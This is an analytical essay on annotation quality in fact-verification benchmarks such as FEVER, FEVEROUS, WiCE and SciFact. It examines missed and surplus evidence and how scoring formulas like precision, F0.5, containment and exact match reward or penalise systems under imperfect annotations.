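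Metropolitansky and Larson kept the majority's label for 81 percent of claims. For the rest, they used the author's label because the claim needed other articles, there was no majority, or the annotators had misapplied the instructions or missed relevant evidence. They do not report how many claims fall under each reason. But if the 13 percent that needed other articles are all in this group, only about 6 percent of claims (some 34) remain for the other two reasons combined. In that case, restricting the articles led to more use of the author's label than annotators' mistakes did.

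Missing evidence can also hide a disagreement. Of the 81 claims in SciFact-Open with evidence from at least two abstracts, 16 had both supporting and refuting evidence. Someone who found only one side would have no reason to doubt their verdict. Many of these conflicts arose because an abstract was about a narrower question than the claim. For example, most of the relevant abstracts refute the claim that drinking alcohol reduces the risk of cancer, but one indicates a lower risk of thyroid cancer. Whether that abstract should affect the verdict depends on how the benchmark treats special cases.

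### Evidence that annotations are nearly complete

Two groups of researchers have checked for missing evidence and found little or none. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DocScope*, built a benchmark of questions about PDF documents that average 51 pages, for which annotators marked the pages and regions containing the evidence. To test whether the annotations were complete, they sampled 150 cases from the outputs of three models, 50 from each. Four professional annotators then examined whether a page that the model had used contained evidence missing from the benchmark:

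| What the reviewers found on the page | Cases |
|---|---|
| Related to the question, but no direct support for the answer | 109 |
| Content that the model had wrongly treated as evidence | 21 |
| Valid evidence, but the marked evidence was already sufficient | 16 |
| Indispensable evidence that the annotators had not marked | 4 |

Only four of the 150 cases (2.7 percent) revealed a harmful omission, and given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 1 and 7 percent. All four came from the outputs of one model, GPT-5.4. The annotators had left 20 pages with valid evidence unmarked, but 16 of these made no difference to whether the answer had enough support. Feng and colleagues call these 16 duplicates, but their definition covers any page that could also support the answer, so some may be alternative groups of evidence.

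This is good evidence that annotators can find nearly everything essential in a single document, but the review, like pooling, could find only what at least one model had found. The annotations had also been checked far more than usual. Annotators could compare their work with a model's output and revise it, and two senior colleagues then reviewed every question. FEVER's annotators, who had a few minutes per claim, would probably have done worse. Even with this much checking, Feng and colleagues concede that it is difficult to guarantee a unique minimal set of evidence in long documents.

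The other check is more relevant to the argument because it covers WiCE, one of the two datasets that Li and colleagues used. In this check, Alt and colleagues found the annotated groups exhaustive. But they report no counts and do not give the sample size, even in the appendix on how they built their benchmark. The size matters because if they inspected 30 claims and found nothing missing, for example, as many as one claim in ten could still have a missing group.

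An example in another of their appendices gives some reason for doubt. The claim is about a national service scheme enacted in 1951 and in force until 1959, and the benchmark lists three groups of evidence for it: sentences 9 and 18, sentences 14 and 18, and sentences 1, 10 and 14. Sentence 9 mentions the National Service Act 1951, and sentence 14 gives the date of the first call-up notice that year. Sentences 9 and 14 each work alongside sentence 18, so we would expect sentence 9 to be able to replace sentence 14 in the third group too, unless sentence 14 adds something there that sentence 9 lacks. But the benchmark doesn't list sentences 1, 9 and 10 as a group.

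WiCE has an advantage over FEVER here. Its annotators judged which sentences support each part of a claim, and the groups for the whole claim are formed by combining one supporting sentence per part. If one part has two supporting sentences and another has three, this produces six groups without an annotator having to notice any of them. In Alt and colleagues' benchmark, claims from WiCE have an average of 4.9 groups, compared with 2.1 for FEVER and 1.0 for HoVer. This method plausibly makes WiCE's groups more complete, though a sentence that annotators overlooked for one part would still be missing from every group that should include it.

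The amount of text annotators had to search explains most of the apparent conflict between these findings. The many omissions were in searches of Wikipedia, PubMed, a news archive and half a million abstracts, while the checks that found few covered single documents and lists averaging between 13 and 42 sentences. FEVER's groups can include all the evidence in a list of 13 candidates even though an expert could find 34 more sentences elsewhere in Wikipedia.

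In large collections, annotators leave out many duplicates, and some "not enough information" verdicts are wrong because the annotator missed the evidence. Annotators also miss alternative groups, but none of these studies counted those separately from duplicates, so their frequency is unknown. The claim that annotators "usually do not find every valid one" is still a conjecture for short lists of candidates, which Li and colleagues used in their own tests on sentences from WiCE and SciFact. SciFact-Open cannot settle this question, because Wadden and colleagues found sentence-level evidence too expensive to collect and recorded only which abstracts contained evidence.

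## Whether annotators select more than is needed

Li and colleagues' second premise is that annotators tend to mark more pieces of evidence than a claim needs, because the extra ones provide context. Surplus evidence is harder to detect than missing evidence. A researcher can prove that an annotator missed a sentence by finding it, but proving that a marked sentence is surplus requires removing it and judging whether the others still settle the claim. Most published figures instead come from comparing what different people marked for the same claim.

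### When one selection contains another

Aly and colleagues checked the quality of FEVEROUS on 8,474 annotations, about a tenth of the total, by having two or three people verify each claim. Pairs of annotators marked identical evidence for 42 percent of the claims, and their selections overlapped by at least 70 percent for 74 percent of them. For 27 percent, one annotator marked everything the other did and more. These were nearly half of the claims where the evidence differed.

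Aly and colleagues take this as a sign that some evidence contains more than the claim requires. They suggest, for example, that an annotator may have found the same information twice and put both pieces in one group instead of separate groups. In the K-Rock example, that would mean recording {e1, e2, e3} instead of {e1, e2} and {e2, e3}.

However, the subset figure cannot show which annotator was wrong. Suppose one annotator marks a set A and the other marks a larger set B that contains it. If A is sufficient, the second annotator selected too much. If A is insufficient, the first annotator selected too little, and B may be exactly right. For the claim about the Rodney King riots, an annotator who marked only the sentence placing the riots in Los Angeles County would have a proper subset of the correct pair. Telling the two cases apart requires judging whether A settles the claim, and the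 27 percent figure does not include that judgment.

The true rate of over-selection could also be higher or lower than this figure. The figure misses cases where two annotators add the same unnecessary sentence, because their selections are identical and count towards the 42 percent. It also misses cases where they add different unnecessary sentences, because neither selection contains the other. And some subsets may involve no unnecessary evidence. FEVEROUS allows up to three groups of evidence per claim. If the comparison pooled each annotator's groups, someone who found one group would have a proper subset of the evidence from someone who found that group and a valid alternative.

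The same ambiguity applies to the WiCE groups that contain another marked group for the same claim. Li and colleagues assumed in their tests that every marked group fully supports its claim. If so, the larger group has surplus pieces, which contradicts their other assumption that every marked group is minimal. They still kept both groups as references.

In *WICE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used a language model to split each Wikipedia claim into an average of three subclaims. Five crowd workers then judged each subclaim in the development and test sets and marked the supporting sentences. Workers who chose the majority verdict marked exactly the same sentences for 56.1 percent of supported subclaims, but for only 34.4 percent of partially supported ones. The lower figure makes sense because the evidence for a partially supported subclaim is never complete, so how much to mark is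 largely up to the worker.

### Evidence that annotators select too little

Some benchmarks leave little room for unnecessary sentences. For the FEVER claims in the benchmark that Alt and colleagues assembled, groups average 1.4 sentences. Each group needs at least one, so annotators can have added at most 0.4 unnecessary sentences per group on average. SciFact also leaves little room, because nearly all its rationales are a single sentence. Over-selection could still be common among groups with several sentences, but in these two benchmarks it can affect only a minority of the evidence.

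WiCE's annotations could contain more surplus. Its groups in the same benchmark average 2.8 sentences, while the smallest group for each claim averages 2.0. Some of the difference may be unneeded sentences, but some may come from valid alternatives that happen to be longer, like the two later sentences about George Washington.

Annotators also sometimes make the opposite error and select too little evidence. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples from their own dataset, FEVER, and judged 91.2 percent of them correct, which leaves about 20 faulty ones. Only four of these had the wrong verdict, and most had the right verdict but not enough evidence to justify it. Insufficient evidence therefore accounts for at most 16 examples, or 7 percent of the sample.

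This is direct evidence of under-selection, but weaker evidence against over-selection. Thorne and colleagues checked whether the verdict and evidence were accurate, but do not report testing whether any sentence in a group was unnecessary, so an example with one sentence too many could have passed. FEVER's high precision against expert annotators has the same limitation, because a redundant sentence counts as correct if the experts also marked it as evidence.

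FEVER's advice to err on the side of caution was a response to this problem. It should lead annotators to leave out less of the needed evidence but mark more sentences that someone else would consider unnecessary. Since annotators differ in how much evidence they need before they feel sure, a large dataset will probably contain both errors.

A single selection can include unneeded sentences and also omit needed ones. If a claim needs sentences a and b, an annotator might mark a and two irrelevant sentences. The number of sentences selected would suggest over-selection, but the more serious problem is that b is missing.

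### Reading more than is needed

Alt and colleagues had five computer science students judge 100 claims by reading, one at a time, sentences that a language model had ranked by usefulness. The students gave a verdict when they felt they had read enough. They read 2.48 sentences per claim on average, while the smallest annotated groups contained 1.88 on average. Alt and colleagues attribute the difference of 0.60 to people reading slightly further to become more confident.

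Their other results suggest that confidence explains only part of the surplus. A surplus of 0.60 comes to about 60 sentences over 100 claims, but the participants read more than necessary for only 10 percent of the claims. If those ten claims accounted for the whole surplus, the participants would have read about six extra sentences for each. The ranking more likely caused much of the surplus by placing unhelpful sentences ahead of ones the reader needed. In the main experiment, the same ranking method put a complete smallest group at the top for only 62.9 percent of claims.

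Reading extra sentences for confidence also doesn't necessarily lead to over-selection. A person can read five sentences, conclude that two of them settle the claim, and mark only those two. The participants in this study marked nothing, so the study cannot show what they would have included in an evidence group. Its findings still make the motive that Li and colleagues describe more plausible, because annotators may want to keep a sentence that made them more confident.

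On the other hand, if participants read too much for only one claim in ten, they were fairly good at recognising when they had enough. They also gave the correct verdict for 94 percent of the claims. These figures are rough because there were only five participants, all from one university, but they don't suggest that people have a strong general tendency to keep collecting evidence after a claim is settled.

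A second condition in the study shows that longer selections are not always sufficient. Participants saw a set of sentences that a language model had selected, and could not change how many they got. These sets averaged 3.85 sentences, about twice as many as the smallest annotated groups. Yet participants could not decide on a verdict for 23 percent of the claims, compared with 5 percent when they used the ranked list. Alt and colleagues conclude that the selected sets often contained too little evidence.

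### How instructions affect the number of pieces

Annotators often select several pieces of evidence because they were asked to. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark for checking language models' answers against the web. Its guidelines ask annotators to collect the five most relevant snippets of text for each claim. They allow annotators to stop earlier if fewer snippets from reliable sources are sufficient, and encourage them to collect more for controversial topics.

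Finding evidence took so long that Wang and colleagues had a retrieval system supply the snippets. The final dataset has five snippets for each of 661 claims, or 3,305 in total, and annotators judged 2,057 of them irrelevant. Annotators could settle 439 of the claims using the snippets. For those claims, 690 snippets fully supported the claim and 150 refuted it. That is almost two decisive snippets per claim on average, when one would normally be enough.

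Someone who treated these five snippets as an evidence group would find much surplus, but this would not show how people select evidence, because the collection was never meant to be minimal. The guidelines also ask annotators to record whether each snippet is sufficient on its own to verify the claim, which helps later researchers extract small sufficient groups from the collection.

A different instruction produces a different kind of large evidence set. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) turned yes-or-no search questions into claims and had crowd workers check them against whole Wikipedia articles. The workers highlighted any sentence sufficient to persuade them that the claim was true or false. In the training data, about 12 percent of the sentences they read were labelled as supporting or refuting evidence, which is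 roughly seven per claim, compared with an average of 1.2 in FEVER.

This difference comes partly from the amount of text, since FEVER uses only the introductions of articles, and partly from the instruction. If each highlighted sentence is persuasive on its own, the seven sentences are seven alternative groups of one sentence each. If the instruction had asked for a single minimal group, highlighting all seven would be heavy over-selection.

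Asking annotators to find minimal groups of evidence does not guarantee small groups. The human reference sets in MiniVer-V were meant to be minimal, but they average 3.74 pieces, with a median of three, according to Chen and colleagues.

Some claims need many pieces of evidence. To verify that a country won the most gold medals, Aly and colleagues had FEVEROUS annotators highlight every cell in the relevant table row or column. Every cell is needed because a country whose cell was left out might have won more. The size of an evidence group is therefore little help in judging whether annotators selected too much unless we know what the claim requires.

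A final check for missing evidence can also lead annotators to select too much. Before submitting, FEVEROUS annotators saw their evidence and verdict on a confirmation screen so that they could make sure they had highlighted everything required. SciFact's guide also includes the opposite check, in which annotators remove any sentence that the others make unnecessary. We might therefore expect more surplus evidence in FEVEROUS, but its claims are also longer and more complicated, so the two datasets are hard to compare.

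### Whether context is surplus

Li and colleagues treat sentences that provide context as breaking non-redundancy and minimality. This is correct only if the remaining sentences settle the claim without them. Suppose the claim is that Manchester United beat Arsenal 5–4, and a match report contains the sentence "United won 5–4 at Arsenal". An earlier sentence identifies United as Manchester United. Several English football clubs have "United" in their names, so a reader needs the earlier sentence to be sure which club won.

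An annotator who follows FEVER's guidelines should mark both sentences. A reader who sees only those sentences needs both, because the claim does not follow without the identifying sentence. But if the reader also sees the page title, "Manchester United", the sentence with the score is enough. Whether the annotator has selected too much therefore depends on what else the reader sees.

In real examples, it is often harder to tell what evidence is needed. One WiCE subclaim is that "United defeated Arsenal 5–4", and the supporting sentence reports that the "Busby Babes" held on for a famous 5–4 victory. The sentence names neither club, so the reader has to know that the Busby Babes were Manchester United's young team of the 1950s. Kamoi and colleagues classify the example as one that requires background knowledge. If the article explained the nickname, an annotator who marked the explanation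 would be adding missing evidence.

Sometimes the ambiguity is in the claim instead. FEVER's example is "David Beckham was with United", which annotators might accept based on a sentence about his debut for Manchester United. The evidence names the club in full, but the claim does not, and Thorne and colleagues point out that Wikipedia has many Uniteds, including United Airlines. Annotators could resolve the name because they knew which page the claim was about. More evidence about Manchester United would not help a reader who doesn't know which United the claim refers to.

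Sentences that depend on context are common. Kamoi and colleagues examined 50 claims from each of three datasets and sorted them by the type of reasoning needed to verify them. For 28 percent of the FEVER claims and 14.2 percent of the WiCE subclaims, the evidence almost repeated the claim, but the reader first had to resolve a pronoun or something similar. These percentages probably underestimate how often context matters, because when several categories applied, they assigned only the most difficult one. A claim that required both an inference and a resolved pronoun counted only as an inference.

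Alt and colleagues, by contrast, describe the annotated groups in FEVER, HoVer and WiCE as both minimal and decontextualized. This conflicts with the 28 percent figure if "decontextualized" means that each sentence is clear without its surroundings, but not if it means that readers receive the necessary context separately.

Benchmarks handle this context differently. FEVER's annotators could use a page's title to work out who "he" or "she" was, but the dataset did not record when they used it. FEVEROUS attaches the page title and section titles to every piece of evidence, along with the nearest row and column headers for table cells. Aly and colleagues count all of these as context, not evidence, but annotators have to select a table's caption explicitly if it matters.

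One FEVEROUS claim mentions the pen names of the writer Lewis B. Patten. The evidence for that part of the claim is a sentence that begins "He often published under the names". This sentence is enough because the page title gives his name. In a benchmark without attached titles, a careful annotator would need to select another sentence for the same claim to show who "he" is.

The support checker of Li and colleagues also receives context beyond the selected sentences. Its prompt asks whether a claim is supported by evidence "with short contexts". A sentence that only identifies a person or club may therefore be redundant for the model, even though a reader with only the selected sentences would need it. Some of the apparent over-selection could come from this difference in standards.

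This weakens the premise but doesn't refute it, because some context only makes the evidence more pleasant to read. In the George Washington example, the sentence about his army command adds background to the opening sentence but doesn't supply any missing information. A sentence of context is necessary only if a reader couldn't tell who or what the evidence is about without it.

### Rewriting sentences to stand alone

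Rewriting the candidate sentences before anyone selects from them can separate the two kinds of context. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) define this task in *Decontextualization* as rewriting a sentence so that it keeps its meaning and people can interpret it without its surroundings. They collected examples from Wikipedia and trained models to do it automatically. The sentence about Patten would become "Lewis B. Patten often published under the names", followed by the same list.

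*DnDScore* (2024) summarises the edits a rewriter can make: completing a name or replacing a pronoun, removing connecting words such as "however", supplying a missing link to the rest of the text, or adding background information. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) prompted a language model to resolve references and fill in implicit information while keeping the sentence as close as possible to its original form.

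If candidate sentences were rewritten to name the people and places they refer to, annotators would no longer need to select separate sentences that identify them. Any extra sentences they still selected would be better evidence of over-selection. An experiment could give one group of annotators the original sentences and another group the rewritten ones, then compare how many each group selected. If the group with the rewritten sentences selected far fewer, much of the apparent surplus would have been necessary context.

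Rewriting doesn't work for every sentence. The system in *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (2024) labels some sentences as impossible to rewrite and leaves them unchanged. Rewriting also doesn't guarantee that the evidence is minimal, because someone still has to decide how much to add to each sentence. A sentence packed with background counts as one piece, but it is no more minimal than two short ones. *DnDScore* describes earlier work on how much to add in biographies of people who share a name, where adding too little leaves it unclear which person is meant.

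### How merging creates surplus

Benchmarks often collect selections from several annotators, and merging them can break the required properties even if every annotator was exactly right. Suppose {a, b} and {b, c} are both minimal groups for a claim. Their union, {a, b, c}, is sufficient but redundant, because it stays sufficient if either a or c is removed.

Majority voting looks safer, since it should remove sentences that only one person considered necessary. But it can fail in either direction. In each row of the table below, three annotators have each found a different minimal group:

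| The three selections | Union | Pieces chosen by at least two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c} | {a, b, c}, redundant | {a, b, c}, redundant |
| {a, b}, {b, c}, {b, d} | {a, b, c, d}, redundant | {b}, insufficient |
| {a}, {b}, {c} | {a, b, c}, redundant | nothing |

The first row could come from a claim that a singer won at least two awards, with three sentences that each report a different award. Any two would be enough, but the vote keeps all three. For the second row, suppose three sentences each describe Los Angeles County as the country's most populous, and each annotator pairs a different one with the sentence about the Rodney King riots. The vote keeps only the sentence about the riots, which cannot settle the claim by itself. In the third row, each annotator selects a different sentence that is sufficient alone, and the vote discards them all.

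Voting on each sentence separately fails because sufficiency and non-redundancy are properties of the whole set of sentences. Voting makes more sense when annotators judge whether each sentence is persuasive alone, as in the dataset built from yes-or-no search questions. That dataset combined up to five annotations of each passage using MACE, a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable annotators. However, the dataset cannot record that two sentences are persuasive only together.

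For the WiCE subclaims that Li and colleagues used, the smallest human group averages 1.31 sentences and the union of all the groups averages 2.78, so more than half of the sentences in the union are not in the smallest group. The share that is truly unneeded may be slightly lower, because choosing the smallest group favours annotators who marked too little.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the extra sentences add little. They gave a language model either the smallest human group or the union, asked it to write a claim that the evidence fully supported, and measured how many words the result shared with the original claim. The score was 0.294 for the smallest group and 0.302 for the union, although the union contained almost twice as many words. When they kept only the first sentences of the union, as many as were in the smallest group, the score fell to 0.264. The smallest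 groups therefore seem to retain nearly all of the relevant content, and more of it than an arbitrary cut with the same number of sentences. Word overlap is a crude measure, though, and could fail to show that a single missing detail makes the evidence insufficient.

Li and colleagues write that earlier work, including WiCE, used the union of annotators' groups as training labels. In the WiCE paper, however, Kamoi and colleagues say they kept each worker's set of sentences for a subclaim separate. They preferred this to a union because different sentences can contain the same information, such as a date.

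WiCE builds the groups for whole claims by combining sets from different subclaims, which can also add unnecessary sentences. Suppose that either sentence a or sentence b supports the first subclaim, while only b supports the second. The combinations are {a, b} and {b}. The first includes a unnecessarily, since b supports both subclaims, even though no annotator made a mistake. This procedure may explain some of the difference in size between the average and smallest groups for WiCE claims.

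FEVEROUS avoids merging errors by leaving duplicate annotations out of the dataset, so each claim has evidence from only one person, but this discards the second annotator's evidence. Keeping each annotator's groups separate, as Kamoi and colleagues did for subclaims, preserves more information. When one group contains another, a reader can then check whether the smaller one is sufficient.

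## What scores against annotators measure

How far missed evidence and surplus pieces distort a system's score depends on the formula, and benchmark designers have chosen quite different ones.

### Counting the pieces in common

Let *A* be the set of evidence pieces that a system returns for a claim, and *G* a group that an annotator marked. Most measures start from the overlap *A* ∩ *G*, the pieces that appear in both. With vertical bars for the number of pieces in a set:

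- precision = |*A* ∩ *G*| / |*A*|
- recall = |*A* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

A system can easily raise one at the expense of the other. When Kamoi and colleagues tested BM25, a standard word-matching method, on whole claims in WiCE, its recall was 98.6 percent and its precision 9.0 percent. It found nearly everything by returning roughly eleven sentences for each one that an annotator had marked. An F-score combines the two values, so that a system needs both to do well:

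F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The Fβ score with β = 1 is F1, which weights precision and recall equally, and with β = 0.5 it is F0.5, which gives precision more weight.

Many claims have several marked groups, so the scorer must choose which one to compare the answer with. Kamoi and colleagues compute F1 against every group and keep the highest value. An empty answer scores zero. Li and colleagues use a similar rule, *best soft match*. They pick the group with the highest F0.5 and report precision, recall and F0.5 against it. They also report *exact match*, which is 1 if *A* is identical to one of the marked groups and 0 otherwise.

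Choosing by F0.5 instead of F1 can change which annotator's group of sentences a system is compared with. Suppose a system returns {a, b}, one annotator marked only a, and another marked a, b and three more sentences. F1 is higher for the short group (0.67 versus 0.57), while F0.5 is higher for the long one (0.77 versus 0.56). The system's recall is 1 against the short group and 0.4 against the long one, so choosing by F0.5 can give a lower recall than choosing by F1.

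### Requiring a complete group

A system that retrieves one sentence of a two-sentence group gets a recall of 0.5, even though that sentence alone may leave the claim entirely unsettled. FEVER's main score gives no partial credit. If the annotators marked groups *G*1, *G*2 and so on, a system scores 1 on a claim when its verdict is correct and *A* contains every piece of at least one *G*i, and 0 otherwise. For "not enough information" claims, a correct verdict is enough. The FEVEROUS score of Aly and colleagues has the same form, but their annotators also recorded evidence for "not enough information" claims, and systems must return it.

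Thorne and colleagues' scoring software for FEVER's 2018 competition counted a claim toward recall only if the system returned a complete group of marked sentences. A recall of 85 percent therefore means that the system returned complete groups for 85 percent of the claims, which is harder than finding 85 percent of the marked sentences.

If containment were the only requirement, a system could score well by returning all of Wikipedia, so benchmarks cap the size of the answer. FEVER allows five sentences, SciFact three, and FEVEROUS five sentences plus 25 table cells. These caps are loose, since a system that narrowed its search to 13 sentences and picked five at random would include any given sentence 38 percent of the time and any given pair 13 percent of the time.

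The competition's results show that precision counts for little under this rule. The team Papelo had an evidence precision of 92 percent but came fourth, with a FEVER score of 57.4 percent. The UCL Machine Reading Group came second with 62.5 percent, although its precision was only 22 percent. That precision is about what a system gets if it always submits the full five sentences and annotators marked one of them as evidence.

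SciFact has a containment score too, but Wadden and colleagues added a stricter sentence-level measure. It counts a returned sentence as correctly selected only if the rest of a rationale containing it is also returned. *Scientific Claim Verification with VERT5ERINI* (Pradeep, Ma and colleagues, 2020) expresses this condition formally. If *A* is the set of returned sentences, some rationale *R* must satisfy both *s* ∈ *R* and *R* ⊆ *A* for a sentence *s* to count. Wadden and colleagues did not cap the number of sentences for this measure, because extra sentences already lower the precision.

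Li and colleagues write that SciFact's task does not penalise non-minimal groups, which is true of the containment score. The sentence-level measure does penalise a sentence that belongs to no rationale, but a system can return two complete rationales where one would do without penalty, and it loses recall if it returns only one of them.

Alt and colleagues think that any measure of a fixed set forces a bad trade-off, because a system that aims for precision may leave out something crucial and one that aims for recall will bury the reader. They ask systems to rank all the candidates instead, and measure how far down the list a reader has to go. The *minimal sufficient rank* is the smallest *i* for which the first *i* sentences are sufficient. The ideal rank is the lowest value that any ordering could achieve, which is the size of the smallest sufficient group. The score for a claim is then

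1 / (minimal sufficient rank − ideal rank + 1)

and the average over all claims is the mean reciprocal rank. If a claim needs two sentences and the reader has them after three, the score is 1/2. Alt and colleagues also report a success rate, the share of claims for which the ranking reaches the ideal.

Their definition of "sufficient" is that the sentences settle the claim, but the calculation only checks whether the first *i* sentences contain a complete annotated group. So this is also a containment measure, with the same dependence on what annotators marked.

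### One claim under every measure

The K-Rock example involves four pieces of text: the page's title (a), the dated sentence (b), the sentence that names the song (c), and the later sentence about the band's list of unreleased songs (d). According to Li and colleagues, the valid minimal groups are {a, b} and {b, c}. If the only annotator marked {a, b, d}, adding d for context and overlooking {b, c}, the annotation would have both of the faults that Li and colleagues describe.

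| Answer | True status | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 | Exact match | Contains the marked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | minimal | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | no | no |
| {b, c} | minimal | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.45 | no | no |
| {a, b, d} | redundant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| {a, b, c, d} | redundant | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.79 | no | yes |
| {a, d} | insufficient | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | no | no |
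| {b} | insufficient | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 | no | no |

Only an answer with an unnecessary sentence gets a perfect score. The two correct answers are equally good, but one has twice the F0.5 of the other. Both fail exact match and containment, while an answer that returns all four sentences passes containment.

The scores for insufficient answers are more worrying. The pair {a, d} gets the same scores as {a, b} on every measure, although it does not settle the claim. On F0.5, {b} alone scores 0.71, well above the 0.45 for the correct pair {b, c}. So would {d} alone, even though the claim does not need d. SciFact's sentence-level measure doesn't help, because it gives both {a, b} and {b, c} zero for precision and recall.

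Scores for ranked sentences have the same problem. Suppose the marked group is a, b and d, but a and b are enough for a reader. In the order a, b, c, d, the reader could stop after two sentences, but the marked group is complete only after four. It could be complete after three at best, so the score is 1 / (4 − 3 + 1) = 1/2. In the order a, d, b, c, the reader needs three sentences and the marked group is also complete after three, so the score is a perfect 1. With the true groups as the reference, the first order would score 1 and the second 1/2.

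The score falls further if the ranking puts the surplus sentence lower. If d came twentieth in a longer list, the score would be 1/18, however good the start of the list was. Alt and colleagues report that every method they tested occasionally needed ten or more sentences to complete a group, which they treat as a burden on the reader. In some of those cases, the ranking could have begun with sufficient evidence and put an unneeded marked sentence near the bottom.

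The best methods in the main comparison averaged 0.94 on claims whose smallest annotated group was one sentence, but only 0.52 when that group had three or more. Longer groups are surely harder to rank. They also have more room for sentences that aren't needed to settle the claim, which can't happen when the group is a single sentence that settles it.

This example shows what can happen under these formulas, but how often it happens depends on the data, and an annotation as bad as {a, b, d} may be rare. A second annotator who marked {b, c} would also fix much of the problem, because best soft match and exact match would then both give {b, c} full marks.

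### What a perfect system would score on FEVER

FEVER's quality check gives a rough idea of how much missed evidence affects scores. Thorne and colleagues compared the ordinary annotators' evidence with that of expert annotators and found a precision of 95.42 percent and a recall of 72.36 percent. If the experts' evidence was exactly right and a system returned precisely that evidence, its precision against the ordinary annotations would be only about 72 percent, because the ordinary annotators missed the rest.

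Scoring this system against the ordinary annotators swaps the two figures. Its precision is the share of the experts' sentences that ordinary annotators had also marked, which is their recall, 72 percent. Its recall is the share of the ordinary annotators' sentences that the experts accepted, which is their precision, 95 percent. F1 is the same in either direction:

2 × 0.7236 × 0.9542 / (0.7236 + 0.9542) = 0.82

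A perfect system would therefore score 82 percent, while one that copied the ordinary annotators, including their omissions, would score 100 percent. The perfect system would score even lower on F0.5, at 76 percent, because F0.5 puts more weight on precision.

These figures show that a gap of 18 points in F1 can come from the annotations alone. They don't limit how high real systems can score, because no sensible system would return every film in which Akshay Kumar has acted, as the experts did.

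FEVER's containment rule would treat the perfect system far better, because unmarked sentences cost it nothing. It would fail only where every marked group included a sentence that the experts had rejected. But the cap of five sentences brings the problem back for claims with a lot of evidence. If 35 sentences each settle a claim, the annotator marked one of them, and a system picks five at random, it has one chance in seven of including the marked one. (In practice, a good system would probably prefer the same prominent sentence as the annotator.)

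Thorne and colleagues examined 961 of their baseline system's predictions that the benchmark counted as wrong. In 210 of them (22 percent), the system had retrieved valid evidence that no annotator had marked, though some of these predictions also had the wrong verdict. They considered the figure consistent with the annotators' recall. They acknowledged that a system's precision score falls when it retrieves unmarked evidence, but argued that the annotations were still useful for automatic evaluation during system development.

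### Opposite remedies for incomplete annotations

Aly and colleagues and Li and colleagues agree that annotators miss some evidence. Aly and colleagues therefore decided to leave precision out of the FEVEROUS score, while Li and colleagues chose to emphasise precision.

Aly and colleagues reasoned that precision would penalise potentially correct evidence that nobody had annotated. Under their rule, a system loses nothing by adding such evidence to a complete marked group, as with {a, b, c, d} above. But a system that returns only a valid alternative, such as {b, c}, still fails.

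Containment also requires a system to return surplus pieces, such as d, if the annotator marked them. This is awkward for FEVEROUS, where one annotator's selection often contained another's. A system that returns only the smaller selection would pass or fail depending on whose annotation went into the dataset.

Li and colleagues instead aim to penalise groups that are larger than necessary. To support using precision and F0.5, they argue that one minimal group is enough to verify a claim in practice. They also cite their observations that annotators struggle to find every group and propose different ones.

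These observations about annotators are good reasons not to require a system to find every valid group, but they are also arguments against precision, the measure they are meant to support. Precision is the share of returned pieces that an annotator marked, so if annotators miss a valid group, a system that returns it will score badly.

Precision doesn't fall when an annotator marks more evidence than necessary. If a system retrieves {a, b}, its precision is 1 whether the annotator marked only a and b or also marked d. But a system that retrieves only {b} also has a precision of 1, so it can leave out necessary evidence and lose only recall, which F0.5 weights less than precision.

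| Measure | If annotators missed valid evidence | If annotators marked surplus pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Containment (FEVER, FEVEROUS) | Adding it to a marked group is free, but returning it alone fails | An answer without the surplus fails |
| Precision | Returning it lowers the score | An answer without the surplus loses nothing |
| Recall | Returning it alone lowers the score | An answer without the surplus loses credit |
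| Exact match | Returning it fails | An answer without the surplus fails |

Each choice makes some sense in its own setting. FEVEROUS systems search all of Wikipedia, where annotators leave a lot of evidence unmarked. Li and colleagues' systems select from a scientific abstract or the web pages that a Wikipedia sentence cites, where annotators have less to miss. Precision penalizes valid evidence that annotators didn't mark, but this may matter little for a short text. However, their headline measure is exact match, which gives no credit if a system either misses marked evidence or selects anything unmarked.

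### The experiment of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues compared four ways of finding a minimal evidence group. All four used PaLM-2L, a large language model that Google released in 2023, so the absolute scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

- *Direct*: the model sees the claim and the numbered candidates, and returns the numbers of the best minimal group.
- *Classic*: the model judges each candidate separately. If a piece fully supports the claim, that piece is the answer. Otherwise, the answer is all the partly supporting pieces together.
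- *Classic with less redundancy*: the same, except that the model also compares the pieces in pairs and drops the redundant ones.
- *Search*: their own bottom-up search for the smallest group.

The evaluation used 528 subclaims from WiCE's test set, all of which annotators had judged fully supported, and 268 samples from SciFact's development set, excluding contradicted claims.

| Dataset | Method | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
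|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | Direct | 0.456 | 0.176 | 0.522 | 0.203 |
| WiCE | Classic | 0.568 | 0.338 | 0.554 | 0.367 |
| WiCE | Classic, less redundancy | 0.570 | 0.425 | 0.526 | 0.442 |
| WiCE | Search | 0.640 | 0.809 | 0.423 | 0.684 |
| SciFact | Direct | 0.243 | 0.235 | 0.652 | 0.269 |
| SciFact | Classic | 0.479 | 0.468 | 0.478 | 0.470 |
| SciFact | Classic, less redundancy | 0.479 | 0.491 | 0.476 | 0.488 |
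| SciFact | Search | 0.591 | 0.612 | 0.352 | 0.533 |

On both datasets, the search has the highest exact match, precision and F0.5, and the lowest recall. On exact match, it leads the classic approach by 7.2 and 11.2 points, much less than it leads direct prompting.

Li and colleagues say the other methods did poorly because they return too many pieces. For direct prompting on WiCE, this must be right even if the annotations are flawed, because it returned an average of 6.81 sentences, while the union of all the annotators' selections averages 2.78. The length of its answers also varied widely. If 45.6 percent of them matched a human group of one or two sentences, the others must have averaged about eleven sentences.

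### Why the low recall is hard to interpret

Suppose an annotator marked {a, b, d} as evidence for a claim and the search returned {a, b}. The search was right to leave out d if d is only context, but it missed necessary evidence if the claim needs d. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.67 in both cases, so the scores can't be used to distinguish them.

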